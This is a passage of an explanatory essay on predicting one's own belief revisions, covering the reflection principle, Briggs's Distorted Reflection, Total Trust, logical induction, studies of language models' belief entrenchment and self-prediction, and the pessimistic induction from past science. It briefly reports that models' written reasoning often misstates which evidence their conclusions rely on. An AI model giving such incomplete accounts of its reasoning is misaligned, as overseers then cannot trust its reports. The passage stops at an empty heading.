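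When the sequence ends in certainty, the expected total movement equals the initial uncertainty. If the foundation consulted a new and better evaluator every year until it learned the truth, it should expect a total squared movement of 0.21 from all of them together. It shouldn't expect ten evaluators to produce ten times as much movement as one. Each might shift its estimate a little, or one might cause nearly all of the movement.

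This also limits how often a coherent reasoner can change its mind sharply. Starting from 0.5, its expected total movement is 0.25. Because movement is never negative, the total can exceed 5 at most 5% of the time without pushing the average above 0.25. Augenblick and Rabin lower that threshold from 5 to about 2.07 with a more complicated proof, and suspect from numerical work that the true figure is nearer 1.31. Moving from certainty in one answer to certainty in the opposite answer counts as 1, so even two full reversals should be rare.

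No similar test can detect too little movement in a single case. Suppose a politician will lose an election if he makes one gaffe. Observers might start by giving him a 50% chance of winning and raise it by a tiny amount each day he goes without a gaffe. If they end up certain he will win, their total movement will be very small, even though they reasoned well. The equality also can't be used to detect an error in a move that starts from exactly 0.5, because 2*p* − 1 is then zero.

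The limits on large swings apply to credences because credences must stay between 0 and 1. But if the foundation's model reports only its best estimate of the lives a plan would save, any pattern of revisions could come from a coherent reasoner. To tell whether the revisions were too large, we would also need the model to report its variance, the expected squared error of the estimate.

Real forecasters don't quite behave this way. Augenblick and Rabin examined the predictions of more than three thousand people about nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, credences moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty would justify. By the formula above, this excess movement means credences tended to drift back towards 0.5. So these people could, to some extent, have predicted the direction of their own revisions. Someone at 85% should have expected to become less sure, and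 would have done better to be less sure already.

Forecasters who moved too much on one event tended to do so on others, so this looks like a stable trait. Augenblick and Rabin show that either overreacting to news or neglecting the starting odds could produce excess movement. In the prices of sports bets on the exchange Betfair, they found that movement nearly equalled the reduction in uncertainty, once they had removed rapid changes that were probably noise from trading. For language models, *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) reports widespread violations of the martingale property.

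### When the later judge has lost something

The derivation assumed that a later credence is always an improvement, and philosophers soon found cases where it isn't. In William Talbott's 1991 example, a diner can see that she is having spaghetti but expects to have forgotten it a year later, when she will remember only that she eats it at about 10% of her dinners. Her later credence that she had spaghetti that night will be 0.1, so under the reflection principle she should now doubt that there is spaghetti on her plate.

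An evaluator that never hears about the delay in air-filter orders has the same problem. The model can predict that this evaluator will rate the clean-air plan too highly, but it should not raise its own credence in response. Elga applies the guru rule to one's later self in such cases. The martingale property then holds again, so the model's credence should equal the average of the credences it expects from an evaluator that knows about the delay.

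Evidence can lose its value without disappearing. In a case from Frank Arntzenius, monks toss a coin to decide whether to take a traveller to Shangri-La through the mountains or by sea. If she goes by sea, they later replace her memory of the journey with one of travelling through the mountains. A traveller who goes through the mountains keeps her real memories but can't trust them once she arrives, so her credence that she came that way falls from 1 to 1/2. An evaluator in 2036 would be in her position if it received the foundation's complete records but had some reason to think someone might have altered them.

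Judgement can fail as well as memory. David Christensen's example, also from 1991, is a drug called LSQ, which makes people 99% sure that they can fly by flapping their arms. Someone who knows that she is about to take it shouldn't start believing now that she can fly. van Fraassen (1995) compared such cases to Ulysses, who foresaw that the sirens' song would make him lose his reason. In response, van Fraassen generalised his treatment of opinion and argued for reflection without using a Dutch book. *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle* (Spohn, 2023) takes the original principle to be about learning and other favourable changes, and on that reading LSQ is not a counterexample.

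According to Briggs, a reasoner must obey reflection if it is certain that all the evidence it later acts on will be true and that it will respond to that evidence as it now thinks it should. Under those conditions, any evidence that would later lead it to a credence of *x* in *H* already supports *H* to degree *x* by its present standards. If it learns that its later credence will be *x*, it can infer that it will receive some such evidence, so its credence now should be *x* too.

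Hardly anyone is certain of both. For everyone else, Briggs derives a version with a correction, which she calls Distorted Reflection:

P(*H*, given that the later credence is *x*) = *x* − *D*,

where *D* is the amount by which the reasoner expects *x* to overstate what the true evidence supports. *D* can be different for each *x*, and it is negative if the later credence is likely to be too low.

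In one of her worked cases, a magician named Persi is so eloquent that he will convince his friend of whatever he reports about a coin toss. The friend is 90% sure that he will know the result. Otherwise he will guess, and be right half the time. If he reports heads, the probability that the coin landed heads is 0.9 + 0.05 = 0.95, but the friend's credence will be 1. *D* is therefore 0.05, and if she learns today that she will be certain of heads, she should set her credence to 0.95.

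Averaging Briggs's formula over all the possible verdicts gives a general rule for an evaluator that the reasoner doesn't fully trust:

expected verdict = present credence + average *D*.

Suppose the evaluator favours engineering solutions, and the model expects it to overrate the clean-air plan by 0.1 on average. The model can then coherently hold a credence of 0.7 and forecast a verdict of 0.8. A reasoner can predict which way an evaluator will revise it, on average, only to the extent that it expects the evaluator to err in a particular direction. An accurate forecast of the verdict should include the 0.1, which a foundation should then subtract if it wants to know which plan is better.

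This gives any stubborn reasoner an excuse, because a model that expects criticism can always call the evaluator biased and leave its own credence unchanged. The excuse is good only if the model has evidence of bias other than the expected disagreement, such as the evaluator's record on other engineering questions or what the evaluator's developers have said about its training.

Luc Bovens's case of the small-town scientist tests this. She has what looks like strong evidence for a groundbreaking hypothesis, but she knows that most scientists in her position come to doubt their discoveries within three months, and with good reason. Bovens presents the case as another counterexample to reflection. She should stand by the hypothesis until the contrary evidence arrives, because she only expects that evidence and doesn't yet have it.

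Briggs disagrees, and she is right. If the scientist expects to receive true, unmisleading evidence and to respond to it sensibly, she should lower her credence now, because she already has the record of similar discoveries, which is evidence about hers. Briggs allows that the scientist may have practical reasons to act more confidently, since confidence may help a scientific career. An AI system whose recommendations regularly fail on review is in the scientist's position, but it has less excuse for staying confident.

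Briggs's own counterexample, about a change of standards, is harder to settle. An agnostic is thinking of enrolling at a university where every professor believes that people may choose what to believe. She is 90% sure that studying there would make her a believer in God. Whether this should change her present belief depends on whether she thinks the university would corrupt her judgement, teach her to notice a kind of evidence she has been missing, or do some of both. A present-day model that expects its successors to weigh intuitions differently has to answer the same question about that change. The theory can be used to work out what follows from each answer, but not to choose between them.

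All of these people are vulnerable to a Dutch book. A bookmaker can make a sure profit by trading with someone before and after she takes LSQ. Briggs replies that the profit comes from self-doubt, which she distinguishes from incoherence. Believing both a claim and its negation is incoherent, whereas believing, perhaps on good evidence, that you hold such a pair of beliefs is only self-doubt, which may be accurate.

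### Trusting an evaluator without matching it

So far, trust has meant adopting the evaluator's credence, perhaps after a correction. People often trust an expert more loosely. They would rather the expert made the decision, but they wouldn't adopt all of the expert's credences. In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) work out what this looser trust requires, and the martingale property can fail under it.

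An expert is "modest" if it isn't certain that its own opinions are the expert ones. The best evaluator available in 2036 might well be unsure that it is the best. Nobody can fully obey the reflection principle towards a modest expert. Someone who learns exactly what the expert's opinions are also learns that those are the expert opinions, which the expert itself is unsure of. She knows something the expert doesn't, so she can't match it on everything.

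Dorst and colleagues give an example that applies easily to the foundation. The foundation's credence that the clean-air plan is better is 0.5, and it knows that the evaluator will end at 0.9 if the plan is better and at 0.2 if it isn't. In both cases the evaluator will be closer to the truth than the foundation is now, so the foundation should prefer the evaluator's judgement to its own. But the expected verdict is (0.5 × 0.9) + (0.5 × 0.2) = 0.55, so the foundation can predict that a trusted evaluator will, on average, raise its credence.

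The foundation would be making a mistake if it moved to 0.55 in anticipation. At 0.55 it would expect a verdict of 0.585 and would have to move again. It would keep climbing toward 2/3 without learning anything about pandemics. The predicted rise occurs because the evaluator hedges more when the plan is bad than when it is good.

The martingale property can also hold when the foundation knows that the evaluator will favour the wrong side. Suppose instead that the evaluator will end at 0.2 if the plan is better and at 0.8 if it isn't. The expected verdict is exactly 0.5, so the property holds. A forecast of no average change therefore isn't evidence that a reasoner trusts the evaluator or that it should.

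The condition that Dorst and colleagues put in place of reflection is called Total Trust. For a single claim it comes to two inequalities:

P(*H*, given that the evaluator's credence is at least *t*) ≥ *t*

P(*H*, given that the evaluator's credence is at most *t*) ≤ *t*

If the foundation learns that the evaluator is at least 80% confident, it should be at least 80% confident too, though it doesn't have to match the exact figure. The full condition applies the same idea to estimates of every quantity. Dorst and colleagues prove that it is equivalent to preferring the evaluator's choice to one's own in every possible decision. It is also equivalent to expecting the evaluator's estimates to be more accurate than one's own on every reasonable measure of accuracy. Expecting the evaluator to have a better Brier score, which is only one such measure, does not by itself establish even the two inequalities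 above.

The gap can also come from local trust, which can break the martingale property even when the expert has no doubts about itself. Most deference is local. People trust a weather forecaster about rain, for example, but not about whether to throw out old bananas. Suppose the foundation's credence in its plan is 0.5, and the evaluator will end at 1, 0.6 or 0, with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The evaluator is always right when it is certain, but only half of the plans it puts at 0.6 are good. The expected verdict is again 0.55.

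The foundation would still benefit from letting this evaluator choose. Suppose a bet costs 55 cents and pays $1 if the plan is good. The foundation would decline it and gain nothing. The evaluator would accept whenever it assigned the plan a probability of 1 or 0.6, for an expected profit of about 9 cents. It would lose less from its mild overconfidence at 0.6 than it would gain from its knowledge in the other cases.

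The limit on reversals still holds. It requires only that when the evaluator ends at 0.5 or lower, *H* is no more than 50% likely, which is the second inequality with *t* = 0.5. A foundation that trusts the evaluator only in the looser sense may predict a small average change in either direction. But if its credence is 0.95, it can't assign more than a 10% chance to the evaluator ending at 0.5 or lower.

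### Reasoners that run out of time to think

Probability theory also assumes that a reasoner has already worked out everything that follows from what it knows. If one claim implies another, a coherent reasoner must be at least as confident of the second as of the first. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) applies this to mathematics. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that fact follows from 1 + 1 = 2, as every mathematical truth does, so a perfectly coherent reasoner must be as sure of the digit as it is of 1 + 1 = 2, without doing any calculation.

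A coherent reasoner could never learn anything by thinking for longer. If an evaluator had the same evidence and a thousand times the computing power, the reasoner would have to predict no revision. No real system is like this, and extra computation is one of the main advantages a later evaluator might have.

Garrabrant and colleagues describe a logical inductor, a reasoner that learns by thinking. Each mathematical claim has a share that pays $1 if the claim is true, and the reasoner's credence in the claim is the price at which it will buy or sell that share. Their criterion for good reasoning is, roughly, that no trader who risks only a limited amount and uses an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits from these prices. For example, the price of each claim has to settle down, because if it kept swinging up and down forever, a trader could keep buying low and selling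 high.

"Logical Induction" derives something close to the martingale property from this one criterion. For any series of questions that a computer can generate efficiently, the inductor's credence approaches its current expectation of its later credence, so it doesn't expect more thinking to move its credence in a particular direction on average.

A coherent reasoner can expect more thinking to change its probability a lot. A logical inductor learns to give a probability of about 10% to the claim that some very late digit of π is a 7, if there is no quick way to guess such digits. If it expects to finish the calculation eventually, it should give itself a 90% chance of ending at 0 and a 10% chance of ending at 1. The expected squared change in its probability is then 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, all of it from computation rather than new evidence.

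A reasoner can expect no average change in its credence and still not trust its later self. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter presentation of the work, describes a reasoner at 0.5 that is sure its later self will compute the right answer and then believe the opposite. It expects no change on average, but it has no confidence in its later self. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore prove a separate result about self-trust. Roughly, if the inductor learns that its later credence in a claim will be above *p*, its present credence in that claim rises to at least *p*. This threshold condition is much like the first inequality in Total Trust.

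"Roughly" allows for one exception, caused by self-reference. An example is the sentence "my later credence in this sentence will be below 0.8." If the reasoner learns that its later credence will be above 0.8, it knows the sentence is false, so its present credence should be close to 0. The theorem avoids this by slightly blurring the information the inductor gets about its later credences. Blurring the threshold over a very narrow range is enough.

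Self-forecasts could run into a practical version of this problem. If an evaluator reads a forecast that it will reject a conclusion, the forecast might influence its verdict. The obvious precaution is to withhold the forecast until the evaluator has given its verdict.

Logical induction is a theory of ideal reasoning, and nobody could run it on the foundation's question. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "ultimately impractical". Its guarantees hold only in the long run, and the known bounds on how soon they take effect are poor, so the inductor may be predictably wrong on any particular question at a given date. The later self in these theorems is also the same algorithm run for longer. An evaluator in 2036 would have different training and perhaps a different design, and no theorem about self-trust automatically extends to it.

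*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* uses the mathematicians Ramanujan and Hardy to explain a result about learning to trust another source. Ramanujan produces a stream of true claims without proofs, and Hardy slowly checks them. After enough of them have turned out to be right, Hardy starts believing new ones immediately, even when their proofs are far too long for him to check. A logical inductor does the same with any efficiently generated series of provable claims. This gives limited support to choosing an evaluator by its record on checkable questions. In the theorem, every claim has a proof that the checking process eventually reaches, whereas the foundation may never find out whether more vaccines would have saved more lives.

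## Whether language models revise themselves predictably

When a language model writes several pages of reasoning before it answers, its final credence is a small-scale version of a later evaluator's verdict, because it comes from the same system after more computation. If the model is coherent and trusts its own reasoning, nobody should be able to predict from its starting credence which way the reasoning will move that credence on average. He et al. turned this condition into a test that needs no answer key, so researchers can run it on questions that nobody can settle.

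### The Martingale Score

The test starts with a model reasoning in writing about a yes-or-no question. A second model, the judge, reads the reasoning and gives a probability of "yes" before the first step and after each later one. He and colleagues repeat this for many questions and fit a straight line to the results:

change in credence = *a* + *M* × starting credence

The slope *M* is the Martingale Score. For a reasoner with the martingale property, *M* is zero apart from chance. If *M* is positive, claims that start with higher credence tend to gain more credence, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. If *M* is negative, high credences tend to fall relative to low ones, as they did among the human forecasters Augenblick and Rabin studied.

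Suppose *M* is 0.1 and two claims start at 0.8 and 0.3. On average, the change in the first will be 0.05 higher than the change in the second, so the gap between them will widen from 0.5 to 0.55. The published scores are for single steps of reasoning, and the effect may build up over several steps. Three steps with the same *M* would widen the gap to about 0.67.

He and colleagues tested six models: GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and Llama 4 Scout and Maverick. Some questions were about future events and came from Metaculus and the prediction market Polymarket. Others were contested opinions from r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people post a view and invite counterarguments. In the rest, the model played a conference official who had to accept or reject a research paper after reading its abstract and reviews. The models either reasoned step by step (chain of thought) or debated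 a copy of themselves. They did this under three conditions: with no special instructions, with instructions to be critical of their own opinions, and with instructions to argue only for what they already believed.

This makes 54 setups for chain of thought. The score was positive in 51 of them, and significantly so in 48.

| Type of question | Average score with chain of thought | 95% confidence interval |
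| --- | --- | --- |
| Forecasting | 0.037 | 0.026 to 0.048 |
| Paper review | 0.086 | 0.074 to 0.098 |
| Contested opinions | 0.103 | 0.090 to 0.116 |

Entrenchment was weakest on the questions that events would settle. The foundation's question is only partly of that kind.

Telling the models to be self-critical hardly helped. The average score was 0.072 with that instruction and 0.075 without it. Debate seemed to work better in forecasting, where none of its 18 scores differed significantly from zero. In paper review, however, debate had a higher (worse) score than chain of thought in 13 of 18 comparisons.

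### What the judge adds

He and colleagues used a judge because models' own statements of confidence are often unreliable. But they told the judge to give its own assessment as an "independent third-party observer". The score therefore measures how the reasoning would change a reader's confidence, which may differ from how it changed the model's.

The judge also receives all the steps in one list, including the conclusion. Its instructions are to use only the steps up to each point, but the later steps may still influence it. If seeing the conclusion moves its first number part of the way towards its last, reasoning that ended high will seem to have started higher than it did, and the slope will be positive even for a perfect reasoner.

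Random error has the opposite effect. If the judge's first number is 0.1 too high by chance, the measured change is 0.1 too low, which lowers the slope. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), which reuses the score, corrects for this kind of error. It is hard to say which bias was larger in the original study. Numbers from two human readers and three other models correlated with those from the main judge, GPT-4o, at 0.72 to 0.88, but these correlations measure agreement about levels, not changes. Two judges can both rate a claim at about 0.8 and still disagree about whether a paragraph changed that rating by 0.02.

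One check suggests that the score measures something real, at least in forecasting. Telling the models to argue only for their existing belief should entrench them, and in forecasting it doubled the average chain-of-thought score, from 0.031 to 0.062. In paper review, the same instruction made the score negative for three of the six models. Those were the only negative scores among the 54, and they are hard to reconcile with the idea that *M* simply measures stubbornness.

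The six models date from 2024 and early 2025, and He and colleagues did not systematically study models trained to reason by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good answers. Nearly all strong models now have such training. DeepSeek R1, the only one of the six clearly trained this way, was significantly less entrenched than the others.

Other studies suggest that R1's result wasn't due to chance. *DERELAB* (2026) tested how models change a conclusion when new evidence conflicts with it, and found confirmation bias in 17 of 19 combinations of model and type of reasoning. Longer thinking suppressed the bias in Qwen3-32B. In *Failing to Falsify* (2026), models proposed tests of their own guesses. Recent models with longer reasoning were less inclined to choose tests that fitted the guess, and they solved more of the tasks. The entrenchment that He and colleagues measured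 is therefore probably weaker in today's best models, though these two studies measured something slightly different.

### Why a foreseeable revision may not be worth adopting

Suppose the foundation's model starts at 0.7 and knows from experience that claims it starts at 0.7 usually end at 0.8 after it has reasoned about them. It can forecast its later credence quite well. Whether it should move to 0.8 now depends on how often such claims are true:

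| True claims out of 100 | Brier score at 0.7 | Brier score at 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| 70 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 60 | 0.25 | 0.28 |

In the first row, the model was too hesitant and should have said 0.8 from the start. In the other two rows, reasoning makes the model overconfident, or more overconfident than it already was, and it should ignore its own forecast. In those two rows, the predictable rise is the *D* in Briggs's formula, the amount by which the later credence overstates what the evidence supports. All three rows could produce the same Martingale Score, so the score can't show whether the model started out too hesitant or ended up overconfident unless someone also checks the answers.

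On forecasting questions, He and colleagues found that setups whose Martingale Scores were further from zero had worse Brier scores. A forecaster who always answers 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25. On the line they fitted for chain of thought, a Martingale Score of zero corresponds to a Brier score slightly better than that, and a Martingale Score of 0.04 corresponds to a worse one. This counts against the hesitant start as the main explanation, because stronger entrenchment should then have gone with better accuracy.

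The evidence is still thin. It is a correlation across setups, although He and colleagues controlled for the model, the instructions and the reasoning method. They say they did not establish the same link in paper review, and suggest that acceptance decisions are too noisy to serve as correct answers. Contested opinions have no correct answers to compare with. On average, the reasoning did move credences slightly closer to the truth.

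*From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides a more extreme example of a later belief that was worse than an earlier one. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, answered the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, each time with its previous answers in view. It received no new information about the question, so its average probabilities should have stayed the same. Instead, they drifted for about the first five answers and then settled.

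On a set of commonsense questions, the model was right 78% of the time when asked once, but 50% of the time when Kim and colleagues had it answer repeatedly and took its most frequent answer from a long run. A model that predicted this drop would have had good reason to keep its first answer. However, the unusual instructions for repeated answering may have confused the model. When Kim and colleagues put five independently drawn answers into the prompt before the run, most of the drift disappeared and accuracy returned to 78%.

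They also trained the model so that its early probabilities would match its own later ones. This greatly reduced the drift, with little or no loss of accuracy. With five answers already in the prompt, the trained model had a better Brier score than the ordinary model on all three sets of questions, but with only one answer it did worse on two of the three. Kim and colleagues warn that the method stabilises beliefs whether or not they are correct. Arun noted the same weakness in recursive forecasting.

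### When new evidence arrives

In these experiments, the models mostly had only their own reasoning to work from. An evaluator in 2036 would also have ten years of news, so a model forecasting that evaluator's verdict needs some idea of how much news should change a credence.

Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, tested this with the EvolveCast dataset. They took yes-or-no questions from Metaculus and used users' comments to find moments when something relevant had probably happened. They matched each moment to a news article from the preceding week, which gave them 1,613 question-article pairs. A model estimated the probability twice, once without the article and once with it. Yuan and colleagues compared the change in the model's estimate with the change in the Metaculus crowd's forecast.

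They conclude that models often move their forecasts in the right direction but not nearly far enough. But their figures for direction are weak. When they classified each change as up, down or unchanged, the best model matched the crowd only 35% of the time. Asking directly which way the news should move the forecast raised the best result to 49%. Giving the models every article so far instead of only the latest one did not consistently help, and made the larger models worse at judging direction.

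Part of the apparent sluggishness may come from the measurement. The models answered on a scale from 1 to 10, while any change in the crowd's forecast, however small, counted as a movement. A model therefore could not register a justified change of one percentage point. The crowd is also an imperfect standard, since it may have reacted to the news before the article appeared. The models were also very small by present standards, with at most 8 billion parameters, and those trained in reasoning did better than their counterparts without that training.

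Language models do not always underreact to new evidence. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* tested models that searched for the best candidate among many combinations and received data as they went. Giving them background information helped less than expected, but the Martingale Score and Augenblick and Rabin's measure of excess movement both ruled out the explanation that the models clung to this information and ignored the data. The Martingale Score did find entrenchment in models that were arguing with themselves rather than receiving results.

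*Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (Chai, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studies forecasting agents as they research live questions on the web. From time to time, the agent writes up its evidence and current probabilities, discards everything else and continues from the write-up. These notes record the agent's credences over time, so no judge has to infer them.

Chai and colleagues trained two versions with different reinforcement-learning methods, PPO and GRPO. Their average Brier scores at the first and last write-ups were:

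| Question set | PPO version, first to last | GRPO version, first to last |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ForecastBench (229 questions) | 0.200 to 0.160 | 0.176 to 0.183 |
| FutureX (53 questions) | 0.153 to 0.133 | 0.121 to 0.116 |
| Polymarket-Sim (126 questions) | 0.177 to 0.147 | 0.187 to 0.153 |

Both versions became more confident on all three sets. That is coherent in itself, because a reasoner that expects to learn something should expect to become more confident in whichever answer it ends up favouring. But it should also expect to become more accurate. On ForecastBench, the GRPO version's confidence rose from 69.8% to 74.9% while its Brier score got slightly worse.

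One of the agents had to predict whether a character would say "leprechaun" in an episode of a television series. It started at 0.04 because the word is uncommon. After learning that a central character was half leprechaun and seeing a high price for "yes" on Polymarket, it moved to 0.94 and then 0.95. The answer was yes. By Augenblick and Rabin's equality, a coherent forecaster who starts at 0.04 should expect a total squared movement of at most 0.04 × 0.96, or about 0.038. This agent's movement was 0.81, and a coherent forecaster should move that much in fewer than one in twenty such cases. Chai and colleagues picked the case as an illustration, so it may be one of those rare cases. If it was typical, the agent's first credences were far too extreme, and it could have predicted that it would have to moderate them.

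*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) tested an obvious remedy, making the agent follow Bayes' theorem explicitly, using the model's own estimates of how likely the evidence was under each outcome. The forecasts were less accurate than when the model just wrote down a new probability after each step, even though those informal updates may not be properly Bayesian.

### Whether a model can foresee its own answer

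A model's final answer is often largely determined before it has written any reasoning. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) studied Eternis-Forecaster, a model trained with reinforcement learning to predict events. On open-ended questions, it compared the answers the model usually gave after reasoning with those it gave when made to skip the reasoning. The immediate answer matched the model's most common reasoned answer on 67% of the main test questions, and the model's stated confidence was nearly the same with or without reasoning.

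Reasoning improved accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. On about two-thirds of questions, it raised the probability of the answer that was already most probable. When the immediate answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it in 4% of cases and led to the same wrong answer in 72%. The right answer was usually not among the model's candidates.

How widely the model's probability was spread over candidate answers before it reasoned was a good signal of whether reasoning would be worthwhile, which helps in forecasting whether it will revise its answer. A simple classifier based on that spread and related measures could be used to decide when the model should answer immediately, which cut the text it generated by 30 to 47% with no measurable loss of accuracy. The model's stated confidence was a poor substitute because it tracked how hard a question was, not whether reasoning would change the answer.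 If the foundation asks its model how sure it is, the response may reveal little about how likely the model is to change its mind.

Forecasts of where a model will revise its reasoning face a related problem. Sarfati and colleagues gave a model news articles to use in making forecasts, then removed the articles from its prompt one at a time. In 460 cases the removal moved the model's forecast by more than five percentage points, but in 107 of those the written reasoning changed no more than it would have by chance. A smaller classifier that read the model's internal activity tracked the effect of changes to the evidence much better than the written reasoning did. So a model's account of its reasons is an incomplete guide to which premises its conclusion depends on.

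Earlier studies had also found information about the final answer inside models. In *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (2025), classifiers using a model's internal state before it wrote anything predicted its eventual answer better than chance. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that the model's success could be predicted from the first few words of its reasoning. Despite the first paper's title, a separate classifier made the predictions in both studies, and the model may be unable to report the same information when asked.

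*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can predict the answers they will give after reasoning. It used 196 ethical dilemmas, each with two options, on which three other models strongly disagreed. Each model gave immediate probabilities for the two options. In separate runs it predicted, without reasoning, the probabilities it would give after thinking step by step. It then reasoned through each dilemma ten times, and the resulting probabilities were averaged. For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the predictions were much closer to the reasoned answers than the immediate answers were.

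This is a successful self-forecast over a very short horizon, but the old objection that such forecasts are redundant may apply, because if the model trusts its reasoning, the forecast is just a better immediate answer. When Naphade and colleagues looked inside another model, Qwen3-32B, they found that asking for a prediction made it spread its attention more widely over the dilemma. They suggest that this led to a broader analysis, much as reasoning would. The model may have just analyzed the dilemma a little more thoroughly, without any special insight into itself.

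Naphade and colleagues also found that, across their tasks, models predicted their own behaviour somewhat better than other models predicted it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from earlier work, but adds that none of it shows that models are explicitly aware of how they arrive at an answer. In one of the studies it reviews, models had to predict which of two equally applicable rules they would use for a decision, and all did barely better than chance.

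*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) casts more doubt on any advantage models have in predicting themselves. Models predicted how often they would show various behaviours in evaluations. When they had only an abstract description of the evaluation, the correlation between predictions and results was 0.04. It rose to 0.19 when they saw their own measured history, and to 0.24 when they saw the exact questions. But another model, Claude Sonnet 4, reached 0.28 from the same histories. This suggests that the histories were informative but that the models had no special skill at interpreting their own.

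The two findings are compatible, because Naphade and colleagues mostly tested answers to a particular prompt, while *Strangers to Themselves* tested general tendencies. A model may have a small advantage in predicting what it will conclude about the pandemic budget it is given, but not in estimating how often its recommendations fail. The foundation might get a better estimate of that failure rate by giving the record to a different model.

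## The pessimistic induction from past science

The foundation's model based its 40% chance of revision on the track record of similar recommendations. The longest such record is the history of science, which includes many theories that worked well and convinced most experts but turned out to be false. The pessimistic induction is the argument that present theories are therefore probably false too.

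### Laudan's argument

Most of the debate still starts from a list of failed theories in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (1981), by the American philosopher Larry Laudan. Laudan was attacking scientific realism, the view that theories in the mature sciences are typically at least approximately true. Realists often argue that the success of science would otherwise be a miracle. For example, if germs didn't cause infectious diseases, it would be very strange that so many diseases behave as if they did.

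Laudan's argument against inferring truth from success has four steps:

1. A theory can't be approximately true if its central terms refer to nothing. If there were no genes, no theory of genetics would be close to the truth, however well it had done in tests.
2. Many past theories were successful.
3. As far as we can now judge, the central terms of many of those theories referred to nothing.
4. So many successful theories were not even approximately true, and success is not a good reason to think that a theory is.

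For the second step, Laudan counts a theory as successful if it has worked well, explained a broad range of things and led to confirmed predictions. He thinks a much stricter standard would not help the realist, because then most of science would count as unsuccessful and there would be no success to explain.

His list has twelve entries, and he says he could extend it "ad nauseam". They include the humoral theory of medicine, the phlogiston theory of chemistry, the caloric theory of heat, and the optical ether, a substance that was supposed to carry light waves. The ether is probably the hardest case for a realist. Augustin Fresnel's version of the theory predicted a bright spot at the centre of the shadow of a circular disc, which experimenters found. The physicist James Clerk Maxwell thought scientists had better evidence for the ether than for any other theoretical entity. Atomic theories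 of the same period were much less successful, although atoms exist.

A realist can reply that humoral medicine was not a mature science. But Laudan points out that realists tend to define a mature science as one whose later theories preserve the earlier ones, which makes their claim true by definition. Other realists dispute the first step, or argue that the parts of the ether theory responsible for its success were kept after the theory was abandoned.

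### A counterexample or a forecast

Ruhmkorff, in *Global and Local Pessimistic Meta-Inductions*, separates two uses of this record. One is to supply counterexamples to the realist claim that success indicates truth, such as the ether theory, which was successful but false. Such cases don't show how many present theories are false, and they may not weaken realism much. Mizrahi, in *Historical Inductions*, notes that realists claim only that success usually goes with truth. A few exceptions don't refute that claim, just as a few students who score well on standardised tests and then fail at college don't show that the tests are useless.

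The other use is statistical. Most theories that scientists accepted in the past were false, so most of those they accept now are probably false. Only this version predicts that current theories will be revised. Some scholars think Laudan never intended it, but Ruhmkorff quotes a remark of Laudan's that gives numbers for it. Laudan ventured that for every highly successful past theory whose terms we still think refer to something, there are half a dozen once successful theories whose terms we now think mostly don't. That would make the failure rate six in seven, or about 86%.

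The statistical version concludes that most present theories are false, but those theories are our only grounds for calling past theories false. Pessimists avoid this problem by assuming, for the sake of argument, that most present theories are true. If so, most past theories were false, since they disagree with present ones. By induction, most present theories are also false, which contradicts the assumption. Ruhmkorff objects that this argument still relies on induction, one of the methods that its conclusion gives us reason to distrust.

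The forecast also has no date, so nobody could compute a Brier score for it. Park (2021), in *The Unvirtuous Prediction of the Pessimistic Induction*, complains that pessimists never say when the replacements will arrive, so they could get credit for a true prediction but never blame for a false one.

The probability that a theory will be rejected depends heavily on the deadline. Suppose six in seven successful theories fail within 200 years, with the same risk in every decade. The chance of surviving one decade is then (1/7)^(1/20), or about 0.91. So even if Laudan's ratio is right, a forecaster might give a theory only a 9% chance of being rejected by 2036. With no deadline, the forecast is 86%. By the limit on reversals, someone who thinks there is an 86% chance that a trusted evaluator will reject a theory can't have a credence above 0.57 in it now.

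### What counts as a theory, and who chose the sample

A forecaster has to count theories to get a failure rate, and there is no agreed way to count them. Laudan lists the optical ether and the electromagnetic ether separately, but elsewhere he treats the ethers and subtle fluids of the period, including caloric, as one family, so they could count as one failure or several.

Optimists have the same problem. The philosopher Ludwig Fahrbach's list of theories that have lasted includes both the conservation of mass-energy and *E* = *mc*², which are so closely related that a stricter count might treat them as one. The list also includes the claim that the Earth has had many ice ages. If that is a theory, then so are thousands of other well-established statements, and adding more of them could make the failure rate as low as anyone liked.

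Mizrahi argues that Laudan cherry-picked his cases, perhaps unintentionally. In a random sample, every successful theory would be equally likely to be chosen, but Laudan was looking for failures. Mizrahi makes the same complaint about a newer list of 20 cases by the philosopher Peter Vickers, and thinks a random sample might even support optimism.

The complaint is fair against the statistical version but not against the counterexamples, since showing that something has happened doesn't require a random sample. But random sampling is difficult, because the sample has to come from some list of theories, and people who compile lists tend to leave out theories that nobody uses any more. Suppose there have been 200 successful theories, of which scientists have abandoned 120. A modern reference book covers all 80 survivors but only 20 of the abandoned ones. Someone who draws entries from it at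 random will find that about 20% are abandoned, when the true figure is 60%.

A pessimist can also object to counting every theory that scientists accept today as a survivor, because some are only a few years old. Surviving from 2020 to 2026 is a much easier test than surviving since 1820. It would be better to pick a date, draw a random sample of claims that textbooks presented as established at the time, and check them all decades later. Although this wouldn't show how many of the claims were false, it would show how many later scientists rejected, which is what a self-forecast is about.

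### Whether past and present theories belong together

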